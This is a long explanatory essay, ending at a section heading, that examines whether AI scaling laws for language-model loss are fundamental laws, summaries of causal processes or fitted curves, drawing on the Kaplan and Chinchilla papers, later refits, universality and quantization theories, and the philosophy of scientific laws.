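# Are AI scaling laws fundamental laws or summaries of causal processes?

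## What the scaling relations state and what would make them laws

In machine learning, a scaling law is an equation that relates a trained model's error to the resources used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. When developers make such a model larger and train it on more text with more computation, its error falls along a smooth curve that a formula with a few constants can describe over a wide range. Laboratories use these formulas to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use them more loosely to argue about how AI will develop.

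It is less clear whether "law" is the right word. The curve could reflect something lasting about how networks learn. It could also be the combined effect of many smaller processes, any of which might change, or just a good fit to the experiments run so far.

### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers score the model on text it did not train on, using the probability it gave at each position to the token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.

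N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each token requires about two operations per parameter for the network to make its prediction, and about four more for the training procedure to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND.

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported one for model size. With plenty of data, loss came out as (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, so that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. For four sizes inside the range they tested, the formula gives:

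| Parameters | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 0.65 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 0.54 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 0.45 |

Every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.84, so each drop is smaller than the last. On ordinary axes, with the billion-parameter model at the right edge, the other three points fall in the leftmost tenth of the plot, and the curve falls steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the four points are evenly spaced on a straight line. The steepness of that line is the exponent, 0.076. The coefficient, which is set here by the number 8.8 × 10¹³, only moves the line up or down.

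### The two formulas

A straight line on logarithmic axes goes down for ever, and loss cannot. Nobody can predict the next word of a novel with certainty, so some loss remains however good the model is. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but granted that the trend must flatten before it reaches zero. The single-variable form in common use therefore includes a floor:

L = E + A/N^a

E is the irreducible loss, which L approaches but never falls below. A is the coefficient and a is the exponent. The term A/N^a is the reducible loss, the part that a bigger model can reduce, and only this part forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. Researchers write the same formula with D or C in place of N.

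Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put size and data into one equation. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) gives the loss of a network with N parameters trained on D tokens as L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with the exponents written as α and β. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which the paper identifies with the entropy of natural text, its built-in unpredictability. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of the ideal. B/D^b is the penalty for stopping after D tokens, before the network is as good as its size allows. The published constants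 are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Chinchilla, the model built to test these results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. For the data, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by that is 0.163. The predicted loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and the floor of 1.69 makes up nearly nine tenths of it.

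The same constants show why the split between size and data matters. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used roughly as much compute as Chinchilla, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Its size penalty is smaller than Chinchilla's (0.052), but its data penalty is much larger (0.251), and its predicted loss is 1.99. Even if N grew without limit while D stayed at 300 billion, the predicted loss would only fall to 1.94, the value the formula already gives for Chinchilla. When only N varies, the floor of the curve includes the remaining data penalty as well as the unpredictability of the text, so the E in the single-variable form is a different number from the E in the two-variable form.

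The shape of the relation comes more or less from theory. Hoffmann and colleagues derive its three terms from a standard way of splitting up prediction error, and the same body of theory suggests an exponent of one half for the size term (in two-layer networks) and at most one half for the data term. The fitted exponents are well below one half. Hoffmann and colleagues urge future researchers to find training methods that raise them, which implies that the exponents depend on the training method and are not constants of nature.

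The individual constants are also less certain than the total loss they predict. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from a published plot and refitted the same formula. Their fit has a floor of 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original, and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. For Chinchilla's model size and training data, it predicts a loss of 1.97, close to the original 1.94, but the data penalty is half as large and the higher floor makes up for it. This is a reason for caution in reading the floor, E, as a measurement of the entropy of language.

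### Where the relations came from and what they are for

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu made the first broad measurement in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained the best available models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on nested subsets of the training data, each roughly twice the size of the last, using about 50 years of GPU time. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper, and arguments that scaling relations are laws still rely heavily on this finding.

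*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that knowing a power law exists does not tell an engineer what error a particular model will have. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) therefore fits error as a joint function of model size and data size. Kaplan and colleagues applied the idea to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and gave separate power laws for N, D and C, each valid when the other resources are not the bottleneck. Their evidence covered eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data.

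Engineers use the formulas for two jobs. One is to divide a compute budget between size and data. A split is compute-optimal when it gives the lowest loss for that budget, and at that point one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss as much as one per cent more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan's team had advised putting most of any increase into size. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule minimises only training loss at a fixed training budget, and developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for far longer because it is cheaper to run.

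The other job is forecasting, which means fitting the curve to small runs and using it to predict the loss of a large one. Both formulas remain in everyday use. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), which looks for ways to fit them with fewer experiments, uses a one-variable curve in compute and the five-constant formula of 2022. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the five-constant formula fits the data behind it well but predicts less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target run widens. Choosing the split also meant extrapolating to a scale where nobody had data, since the largest budget in DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments was 3 × 10²¹ operations and Chinchilla used nearly 200 times that.

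### What "law" can mean

The word "law" starts to matter when people make bets of that kind. At one extreme are fundamental laws such as the conservation of mass-energy, which physicists believe to hold everywhere and do not derive from a particular mechanism. Few people, if any, claim that the loss of a language model follows a law of this kind. Kaplan and colleagues note that their scale constants depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens, and so lack "a fundamental meaning".

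Kepler's third law is a more promising comparison. In 1619 he published the rule that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. This is a power law, in which the year scales with distance to the power 3/2, and Kepler got it from data without knowing why it held. Newton later derived it from gravity, showing that the exponent comes from the inverse-square force and the coefficient depends on the mass of the central body. Jupiter's moons therefore follow the same exponent with a different coefficient. The derivation also showed that the rule is slightly inaccurate because planets pull on one another. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list neural scaling laws beside those of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke as "simple empirical laws", and plainly hope for a derivation like Newton's. The comparison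 is a little generous, since no one has yet derived the scaling laws in a form that covers real language models.

Biology has many regularities that hold only under certain conditions. Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, opens with Kleiber's law, on which an animal's metabolic rate grows as the 3/4 power of its body mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier burns only about 1,000 times as much energy. Philosophers have traditionally refused to call such regularities laws, because they expected a law to be universal, free of exceptions and in some sense necessary. Mitchell replies that hardly anything scientists use would meet that standard. The acceleration in Galileo's law of free fall depends on the mass of the Earth, and chemists use the conservation of matter every day although it fails in nuclear reactions.

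So she ranks generalisations by the stability of the conditions they depend on, rather than dividing them into laws and accidents. Conservation of mass-energy is near the top. Galileo's law is lower, and Mendel's laws of inheritance are lower still, because they depend on how sexual reproduction happened to evolve. Kleiber's law would presumably rank near Mendel's, since it also depends on how organisms happened to evolve. A statement such as "all the coins in this man's pocket are copper" is at the bottom, because adding one coin of another metal would make it false. The scaling relations depend on a network design from 2017, a few training procedures, and the text that people have put on the internet, which are all younger and more fragile than the conditions behind the biological laws.

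Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, argues that high-level regularities have conditions because they tend to be the consequences of causal mechanisms, and a mechanism can fail when something it needs is missing, something outside interferes, or another process undoes its effect. This explanation fits the scaling case well. For example, printing money raises prices unless people stuff the new notes into mattresses, and Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas at constant temperature varies inversely with its volume, holds if density and pressure are not too high. Scientists who use a regularity often cannot list its conditions because they do not yet know the mechanism.

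Something similar happened with language models. Developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, during training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that loss is clearly worse when they plan that decline for a run more than 25 per cent longer than the actual one. Their curve therefore depends on matching the schedule to the length of the run, a condition that the 2020 formulas did not include. They also limit their claim that the results do not depend on the dataset to training that goes through the data no more than once. There is no reason to think that these are the only conditions.

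A mere fit describes data without specifying a mechanism or the conditions under which the pattern holds. In the same DeepMind paper, for example, the team plotted loss against model size for each fixed compute budget, fitted a parabola to the points and found the model size at its minimum. Nobody supposes that the true relationship is a parabola. The curve was useful between the points but would be useless far outside them.

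### Invariance

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, proposes asking whether a generalisation is invariant rather than whether it deserves to be called a law. A generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold under some range of interventions. An intervention on X, in his sense, changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X.

The barometer shows why the definition has to be this strict. Falling readings reliably precede storms, in most places and through many irrelevant changes. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, because air pressure drives both the reading and the weather. The correlation is stable but not invariant, and it neither explains storms nor helps anyone to cause or prevent one. This difference is what matters to Woodward, who leaves it to others whether to call an invariant generalisation a law. He has since adopted the word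 himself, and in *Laws* (2018) he defines laws as generalisations that stay invariant under various sorts of changes. Invariance also comes in degrees, as Woodward stresses in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, and a generalisation can have it despite exceptions or a limited range.

By this standard, the scaling relations have strong initial support. A researcher who trains the same design at ten sizes on the same text is intervening on N, and the loss changes as the formula describes. Economists can rarely run such controlled experiments. Some other changes make little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 while holding the parameter count fixed, the loss changed by only a few per cent. Changing the vocabulary, however, shifts the coefficients.

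The test therefore has to specify whether the complete formula with its constants should hold, or the exponents alone, or only the fact that loss falls as some power law. It also has to specify whether the change is to the text, the architecture or optimiser, or the whole method of training, because a relation can hold under one of these changes and fail under another.

The test also separates a controlled experiment from a chart that plots companies' released models against the compute they used. The later models used more compute, but they also had better data, better algorithms and more engineers. The chart may therefore be accurate and still mislead about what would happen if a company bought ten times the chips and changed nothing else.

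### Two chains of causes

Much confusion arises because a smooth curve may summarise either of two sequences of causes that have little in common.

One of them runs inside the network, where small corrections accumulate during training and the network learns patterns in the text, apparently some before others. Simon and colleagues describe this in simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, which learn the patterns in the data in order of strength, starting with the strongest. If language models work in a similar way, a smooth loss curve might result from averaging over a very large number of patterns, each learned separately.

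The other chain runs through the economy. Money buys chips, which make larger training runs possible, and those runs produce models with lower loss. Lower loss tends to increase a model's capability, meaning what it can do on tasks people care about. Capable products then attract more money. Hestness and colleagues described this loop in 2017, in which better accuracy improves products, adoption grows, and investment follows. A trend that depends on this loop is closer to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, than to Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

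The loss formula covers only one step in the economic chain, from a training run to its loss. It doesn't predict whether investors will pay for the run or whether the resulting model will be useful. But the formula has influenced which models developers train. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the 2020 power law led the field to train larger and larger models in the expectation of better performance, and four of the largest, with 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Unlike planets, whose orbits don't change when someone publishes them, AI developers respond to published formulas, so a trend in what they build partly reflects which formula they believed at the time.

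### Three readings

If scaling relations are laws, they, or at least their exponents, hold across a wide class of models and data. Researchers can then rely on them beyond the tested range, as astronomers relied on Kepler's rule for planets unknown in his day.

On the summary reading, the smooth curve is the combined effect of many separate causal steps. It holds only while those steps stay the same, and a change in the data or the training method could bend it in a way no one could predict from the earlier points.

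On the fitted-curve reading, the relation describes only the experiments used to fit it. There is no reason to rely on it beyond them without further evidence, such as a correct prediction for a much larger model.

The law and summary readings can both be true. Boyle's law results from countless molecular collisions, and it is reliable because those collisions are much the same in every thin gas. The two readings differ only when the underlying causal steps change. The summary and fitted-curve readings are also compatible, since someone may be sure that causal steps produce the curve but decline to extrapolate because they don't know what those steps are. The law and fitted-curve readings do conflict, because they give opposite answers about the untested range. Even then, a person can hold one view of the exponents and the other of the coefficients, as Kaplan's team nearly did.

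## The case that they are laws with fixed exponents

People who read the scaling relations as laws usually begin with the range of domains in which they appear. Text, speech and images show these regularities, and games show something similar. Andy Jones trained systems to play Hex, a board game simpler than Go, and found that their playing strength rose along straight lines as he scaled up the training.

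Kaplan (2025) described both the language results and the Hex results in a talk, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*. He is the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and a co-founder of Anthropic, and he spent most of his career as a theoretical physicist. He said the language trends are "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy", and that a pattern that holds over many orders of magnitude will probably keep holding for a long time.

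The comparison with physics is a bit generous. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, by Yizhou Liu, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), fits a formula of this kind to about 200 of DeepMind's training runs, with an average error of 0.4 per cent of the loss. Scaling can't reduce most of the loss, however, and for a model like Chinchilla an error of that size is about 3 per cent of the part it can reduce. That's good for a formula with so few constants, but physicists test their best theories to many more digits.

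Someone at the talk asked Kaplan what sign would convince him that the curve was changing. He answered that he mostly uses scaling laws to find out whether a training run is broken. If the laws seem to fail, he first suspects that "we've screwed up AI training in some way", perhaps through a poor architecture, a hidden bottleneck or too little numerical precision. In his experience over the previous five years, that had repeatedly been the explanation.

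Astronomers reasoned the same way about Uranus in the 1840s. The planet strayed from its predicted path, so they kept Newton's law, looked for an unseen body and found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury but found no such body, because Newton's law was slightly wrong there. Kaplan's approach is sound as long as engineers can identify the fault independently, fix it and see the curve return. Without that check, no result could count against the law. He gave no worked example in the talk, so outsiders can't tell how often the check succeeded.

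A forecast that could have failed is better evidence. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from a power law fitted to much smaller runs. As Liu recounts, none of those runs used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. This counts against the view that the curve describes only the runs it was fitted to. But it is a single success, reported by the company itself, and companies have little reason to publish forecasts that missed.

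### Universality

Successful forecasts don't explain why the exponent has a particular value or show whether a different network would have a different one. Liu and Gore (2026) give the most ambitious answer on the law side in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper that the two MIT researchers published in June. They argue that current language models all share one set of exponents, which follow from a few general features of the models. On their account, changes to the text or the architecture mostly alter the coefficients.

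The idea comes from statistical physics. As a liquid and its vapour approach their critical temperature, the difference between their densities shrinks to zero as a power of the remaining distance to that temperature. In some magnets, the magnetisation shrinks to zero in the same way near their own critical temperature, with the same exponent of about 0.326. Fluids and these magnets have almost nothing in common at the level of atoms, and their critical temperatures and coefficients differ. The exponent is the same because it depends only on broad features, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes. Physicists group systems that share these exponents into a universality class.

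Liu and Gore think that language models form such a class. They draw on three earlier papers, which trace separate parts of the loss to limited training time, limited width and limited depth.

### Training time and Softmax

In its last step, a language model uses the softmax function to turn its scores for every token in its vocabulary into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the scores are close together, the probabilities are nearly equal. To put almost all the probability on one token, the model has to give that token a much higher score than the others. It often has to do this because the preceding words often leave little doubt about the next one.

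Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, worked out how long it takes. They trained a one-layer network, the student, to reproduce the output of a fixed network of the same design, the teacher. The student's weights soon point in the right direction, and from then on they mainly need to grow. Each of the student's scores is then a fixed number multiplied by a common factor, β, which training gradually increases. The exponent follows in a few lines:

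1. For most inputs one score is clearly the highest, and a fairly large β already gives it nearly all the probability. The remaining error comes from near-ties, where the top two fixed numbers differ by less than about 1/β. If the data contain close calls of every size, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss.
2. Training changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. The slope of 1/β has size 1/β², so dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², where τ is training time with each step weighted by its learning rate.
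3. Integrating gives β³ ∝ τ. Therefore β grows as τ^(1/3), and the loss, which is proportional to 1/β, falls as τ^(−1/3).

Halving this part of the loss requires training eight times as long. The argument doesn't use the frequencies of words or topics. The team got the same exponent when they gave the data a power-law structure, added layers or trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits.

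The derivation holds only while β is large but still well below the teacher's value. For scores drawn at random and a vocabulary of realistic size, β counts as large above about 4.55. The teacher's value must be at least 6.87 to reproduce the unpredictability of real text, so language is above the threshold. But if the true value is near 6.87, the output layer can follow a power law only over a narrow range of β.

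The team tested the idea on real models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout training. After the team subtracted a fitted floor from each model's loss, the loss curves for different sizes overlapped and fell with an exponent close to 1/3. The spread of the output scores also grew at about the predicted rate, but then levelled off while the loss kept falling as before. The team suggested that the weights were by then changing direction rather than growing.

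A follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, September 2026), offers a different explanation. Transformers also use Softmax inside their attention heads, the components that set how much weight each earlier token gets. Experiments in small networks show that any Softmax that has to learn a sharply peaked distribution can slow training in this way, wherever it is in the network. In Pythia, the scores inside some attention heads keep spreading at roughly the one-third rate late in training. Liu and colleagues then trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's raw scores, which removes the output Softmax from the training objective. The spread of the output scores levelled off, but some attention scores kept growing, and the tail of the loss still followed an exponent near 1/3.

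This is an intervention of the kind Woodward asks for, and the exponent held under it. But between February and September the group changed its account of the main bottleneck from the output layer to attention without changing the predicted exponent. A theory that flexible is hard to refute with loss curves alone, so the measurements inside the network matter more. The derivation also leaves out the noise from training on small batches of text. Liu and colleagues credit Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow with a more rigorous treatment that includes this noise, but it covers only a single Softmax and was not tested on language models.

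Developers usually show a model each piece of text once, so training time τ is roughly proportional to dataset size D, and a loss that falls as τ^(−1/3) also falls roughly as D^(−1/3). Liu and Gore therefore suggest that the number of training steps limits models more than the supply of text does, and that reusing good text could keep the loss falling. Their fits to dataset size don't test this, because those fits assume that each step uses new text.

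### Width and superposition

A transformer represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space of m dimensions. In ordinary space, three arrows can all be at right angles to one another, but a fourth cannot be at right angles to all three. Language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, along with many more abstract features, in a few thousand dimensions at most. They do this with overlapping arrows, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates the ones that overlap with it.

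In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this cost in a small network trained to compress data into m numbers and then reconstruct it. The data contained up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. By adjusting weight decay, a setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights during training, they controlled how many features the network represented.

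With little superposition, the network stores only the most common features, so its loss depends on how often the others occur. The loss then follows a power law only if the frequencies do. For example, if a feature's frequency falls as 1/rank^1.2, the loss exponent is only about 0.2, and different frequencies would give a different exponent.

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between the features' vectors. When vectors greatly outnumber dimensions, they can only stay so far apart, and at that limit the square of the largest overlap is about 1/m, where m is the network's width in dimensions. For 50,000 vectors, it is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. The loss depends on squared overlaps, so doubling the width halves it. The team found this 1/m behaviour whether feature frequencies followed a power law, fell exponentially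 or declined linearly.

When a few features are far more common than the others, however, the exponent rises above 1 and again depends on the feature frequencies. The small network also has no transformer layers and does not predict text. Still, Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and fit the 1/m pattern, which suggests that real models are in the range where the geometry matters more than the data.

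### Depth and averaging

Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the list of numbers it receives and passes the result on. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that the loss falls mainly because neighbouring layers make similar, small corrections whose separate errors partly cancel, and less because later layers build on the results of earlier ones.

If ℓ layers make independent errors of similar size, averaging them shrinks the squared error as 1/ℓ, and the loss shrinks with it. Liu and Gore explain that if the layers were instead successive steps along a smooth path, more layers would make the path more accurate, and the loss would fall much faster, as 1/ℓ³. Measurements on language models favour 1/ℓ.

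Other researchers have found that transformers often keep working with layers deleted or reordered, as one would expect if many layers do much the same job. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* does find that two groups of layers perform different functions when a model completes a factual statement, though averaging can still occur within each group. The paper therefore calls averaging only the "likely" cause.

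### One exponent for compute

Liu and Gore add the three contributions to the irreducible loss:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E

A large transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. Doubling both width and depth therefore multiplies N by eight and halves the two loss terms that depend on size, which are proportional to 1/m and 1/ℓ. Both terms thus scale as N^(−1/3), provided that the network keeps its best proportions as it grows. For DeepMind's models, the fitted coefficients imply that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64. Any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent, which helps to explain why Kaplan's team found that shape hardly mattered.

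With D in place of τ, the formula has the same form as DeepMind's, but both exponents are 1/3. Equal exponents mean that N and D should grow in proportion, so each grows as the square root of compute. The reducible loss of a compute-optimal model therefore falls as (C^(1/2))^(−1/3), or C^(−1/6).

A developer with ten times as much compute does best to multiply both N and D by √10, or about 3.16. Each penalty then shrinks to 3.16^(−1/3), or about 68 per cent, of its former value, and so does the reducible loss. A hundredfold increase in compute leaves 46 per cent of the reducible loss, and halving it takes 64 times the compute.

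The gain is small in absolute terms. With Liu and Gore's coefficients for DeepMind's models, Chinchilla has a predicted loss of 1.95, of which 1.76 is irreducible and 0.19 is reducible. A compute-optimal model with ten times the compute budget would have a reducible loss of about 0.13 and a total loss of 1.89.

### How well the exponents fit

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to Pythia, to the DeepMind runs that Besiroglu's team had recovered, and to Farseer, a separately designed family with 404 data points. In the main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor. The curves pass close to the data, but this is a weak test because, over a few orders of magnitude, a curve with the wrong exponent can still fit well if the floor and coefficients shift to compensate. The two earlier fits to DeepMind's runs both look reasonable, even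 though their data exponents are 0.28 and 0.37.

The fits in the paper's appendices, in which the exponents can vary too, are more informative:

| Models | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| DeepMind runs | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| DeepMind runs | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| DeepMind runs | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
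| Farseer | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Liu and Gore call these results "broadly consistent" with the theory, which seems fair, since they are much closer to the predictions than one would expect by chance. But the Farseer exponent for parameters falls below 1/3 by about three times its stated error, and the width exponent falls below 1 by about twice its error.

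The stated errors are probably too small as well. Liu's earlier fit, which used the DeepMind runs with the lowest loss, gave a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, compared with 0.34 ± 0.01 in the new one, so the choice of runs apparently changes the exponent by more than the stated errors. For the new fits, Liu and Gore dropped the ten DeepMind runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer points with the highest loss, because the theory applies only to well-trained models. They chose each cut-off to give the most precise coefficients with the exponents fixed, then kept the same selection when they let the exponents vary, so the check is not fully independent of the theory. Their test of C^(−1/6) is not fully independent either, because the curves they use to find the best model size at each budget assume one-third exponents.

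For many forecasts these discrepancies are minor. If N grows a thousandfold, the size penalty falls to 10 per cent of its original value with an exponent of 1/3, and to 12.6 per cent with an exponent of 0.30. The discrepancies matter more for the claim that the exponents are the same everywhere. A better test, which Liu and Gore do not attempt, would be to fix the exponents, fit the coefficients to small runs and publish the predicted loss of a much larger model before training it.

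They also call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification, and say that Pythia's range of sizes is too narrow to settle the width and depth terms. They leave interactions among the three terms out of their formula because they expect them to be small in large, well-trained models. They accept that exponents may depend on the data early in training, before the model's predictions become sharply peaked, and do not know exactly what separates that regime from the later one.

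Even if the exponents are fixed, a developer who knew only the exponents could predict how quickly a model family would improve with scale, but not how good any particular model would be. That also depends on the coefficients, which vary between model families. The fitted coefficient for data is about 2,180 for Pythia, 1,080 for the DeepMind runs and 920 for Farseer. Because the penalty is inversely proportional to the cube root of D, the amount of training text, a model with twice the coefficient needs eight times as much text to reach the same penalty. Differences in test data and vocabulary may explain part of the gap, and Liu and Gore suspect that Pythia's large batches of text also contribute.

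### Loss curves that coincide

The scaling formulas mostly describe the loss at the end of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the whole loss curve in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on records of chess games and on small images, each for its compute-optimal length. They rescaled every loss curve, measuring progress as a fraction of the full run and reducible loss as a multiple of its final value. The rescaled curves for different model sizes fell on top of one another.

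The rescaled curves for models of different sizes matched more closely when the learning rate declined to zero during training. For much of the run, they differed by less than the curves of same-size models trained from different random starting points.

The collapse follows from a formula with separate power laws for model size and data. At the compute-optimal point, the loss due to limited data is a fixed multiple of the loss due to limited model size, whatever that size is. Dividing the reducible loss by its final value therefore cancels out model size. If both exponents are 1/3 and the learning rate is constant, the rescaled loss at a fraction x of the run is (x^(−1/3) + 1)/2. Every model would then have 1.5 times its final reducible loss an eighth of the way through the run.

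The same algebra works for other exponents, so the collapse supports the form of the law but doesn't favor 1/3 over other exponents. The transformers also varied in size by less than a factor of ten, and none were trained on ordinary text. Within those limits, the result strengthens the case that scaling laws are fundamental, because it shows a regularity across entire training runs that a fit to their endpoints might not reveal.

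The work of Qiu and colleagues also gives some support to Kaplan's use of scaling laws as a diagnostic. When they used the same learning rate for all sizes of a simpler kind of network, instead of adjusting it to the width, the curves no longer coincided. The mistake was visible even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical to those of correctly tuned ones. Because the researchers knew what the mistake was, and the curves coincided when they adjusted the learning rate properly, the experiment provides the independent check that the talk lacked.

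### Laws with a mechanism underneath

Even if the exponents come from Softmax, crowded dimensions and averaging, the scaling relations may still be fundamental. Critical exponents in physics also have a lower-level explanation, and physicists trust them more because it shows which details of a material can change without affecting the exponent. A successful theory of neural scaling would show which details of a neural network can change without affecting its scaling exponents.

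However, there is much less evidence for the neural version. Physicists have measured the same exponents in materials as different as fluids and magnets. Liu and Gore's fits cover only three families of transformers, all of which use Softmax and learn to predict the next token. Most of the theory also comes from one group. Liu and Gore expect newer designs, such as models that send each token through only some of their parameters, to keep the same exponents, but they have not yet shown this.

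Their kind of law also allows better exponents. Kaplan called a steeper slope "the holy grail", because the advantage of whoever had it would grow with every increase in compute. Liu thinks that new architectures might escape the present bottlenecks, and his most optimistic estimate is a reducible loss that falls as C^(−1/2). Ten times the compute would then leave 32 per cent of the reducible loss instead of 68 per cent. If developers switched to such an architecture, the present exponents could still be correct for today's transformers, but forecasts that assumed developers would keep building transformers would be badly wrong.

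## The case that they summarise many separate steps of learning

Liu and Gore trace the exponents to features that all transformers share, whatever text they train on. Other researchers start from the text, in which a few patterns are very common and a great many are rare, so a network learns them at different times. It might learn each pattern in a sudden jump or at an exponential rate, and the total error can still fall as a power law. The smooth curve is then a sum over the patterns, and its shape depends on how many there are at each level of rarity.

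### All-or-nothing skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces. They call the pieces quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a single fact, or a procedure such as the addition needed to continue "2534 + 7261 =". A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The exponent then takes three steps to derive:

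1. Rank the skills by how often they help. Skill number k helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(a+1).
2. Until the network learns a skill, it makes a fixed extra error on those predictions. After it has learned the first n skills, the extra error that remains is proportional to the combined share of all the later ones.
3. Adding up 1/k^(a+1) from n onwards gives about 1/(a·n^a), so the reducible loss falls as n^(−a).

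No single skill improves along a power law here. Each one's contribution to the loss drops once, from its full size to zero.

If a = 0.5, a network with the 1,000 most useful skills still has 2.4 per cent of the reducible loss it started with. With 10,000 skills it has 0.77 per cent, smaller by a factor of about 3.2. The extra 9,000 skills reduce the loss so little because each is rarely needed. Skill number 5,000, for example, helps with about one prediction in 920,000.

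Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same amount of the network. A network with ten times the parameters can then hold ten times the skills, and the loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^(−a). Ten times the data helps less, because rare skills seldom appear in the text. Suppose the network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill. From D tokens, it can learn only the skills whose share of the text, multiplied by D, reaches that minimum. Since the share of the nth most common skill falls as 1/n^(a+1), the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 0.5, ten times the data teaches only 4.6 times as many skills and cuts the loss by a factor of 2.2. Training steps have the same exponent as data if a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn.

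The model therefore predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, whereas Liu and Gore predict equal ones. The published DeepMind fit is closer to Michaud's prediction. Its parameter exponent is 0.34, from which the model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the fitted value was 0.28. But the later refit by Besiroglu's team is closer to Liu and Gore's prediction, with exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where Michaud's model predicts 0.26 for data. Michaud and colleagues, who wrote before the refit, compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to settle the question.

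*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the scaling exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, a network learns skills one after another, which makes the two exponents equal. The paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes real scaling either.

### A task made of 500 puzzles

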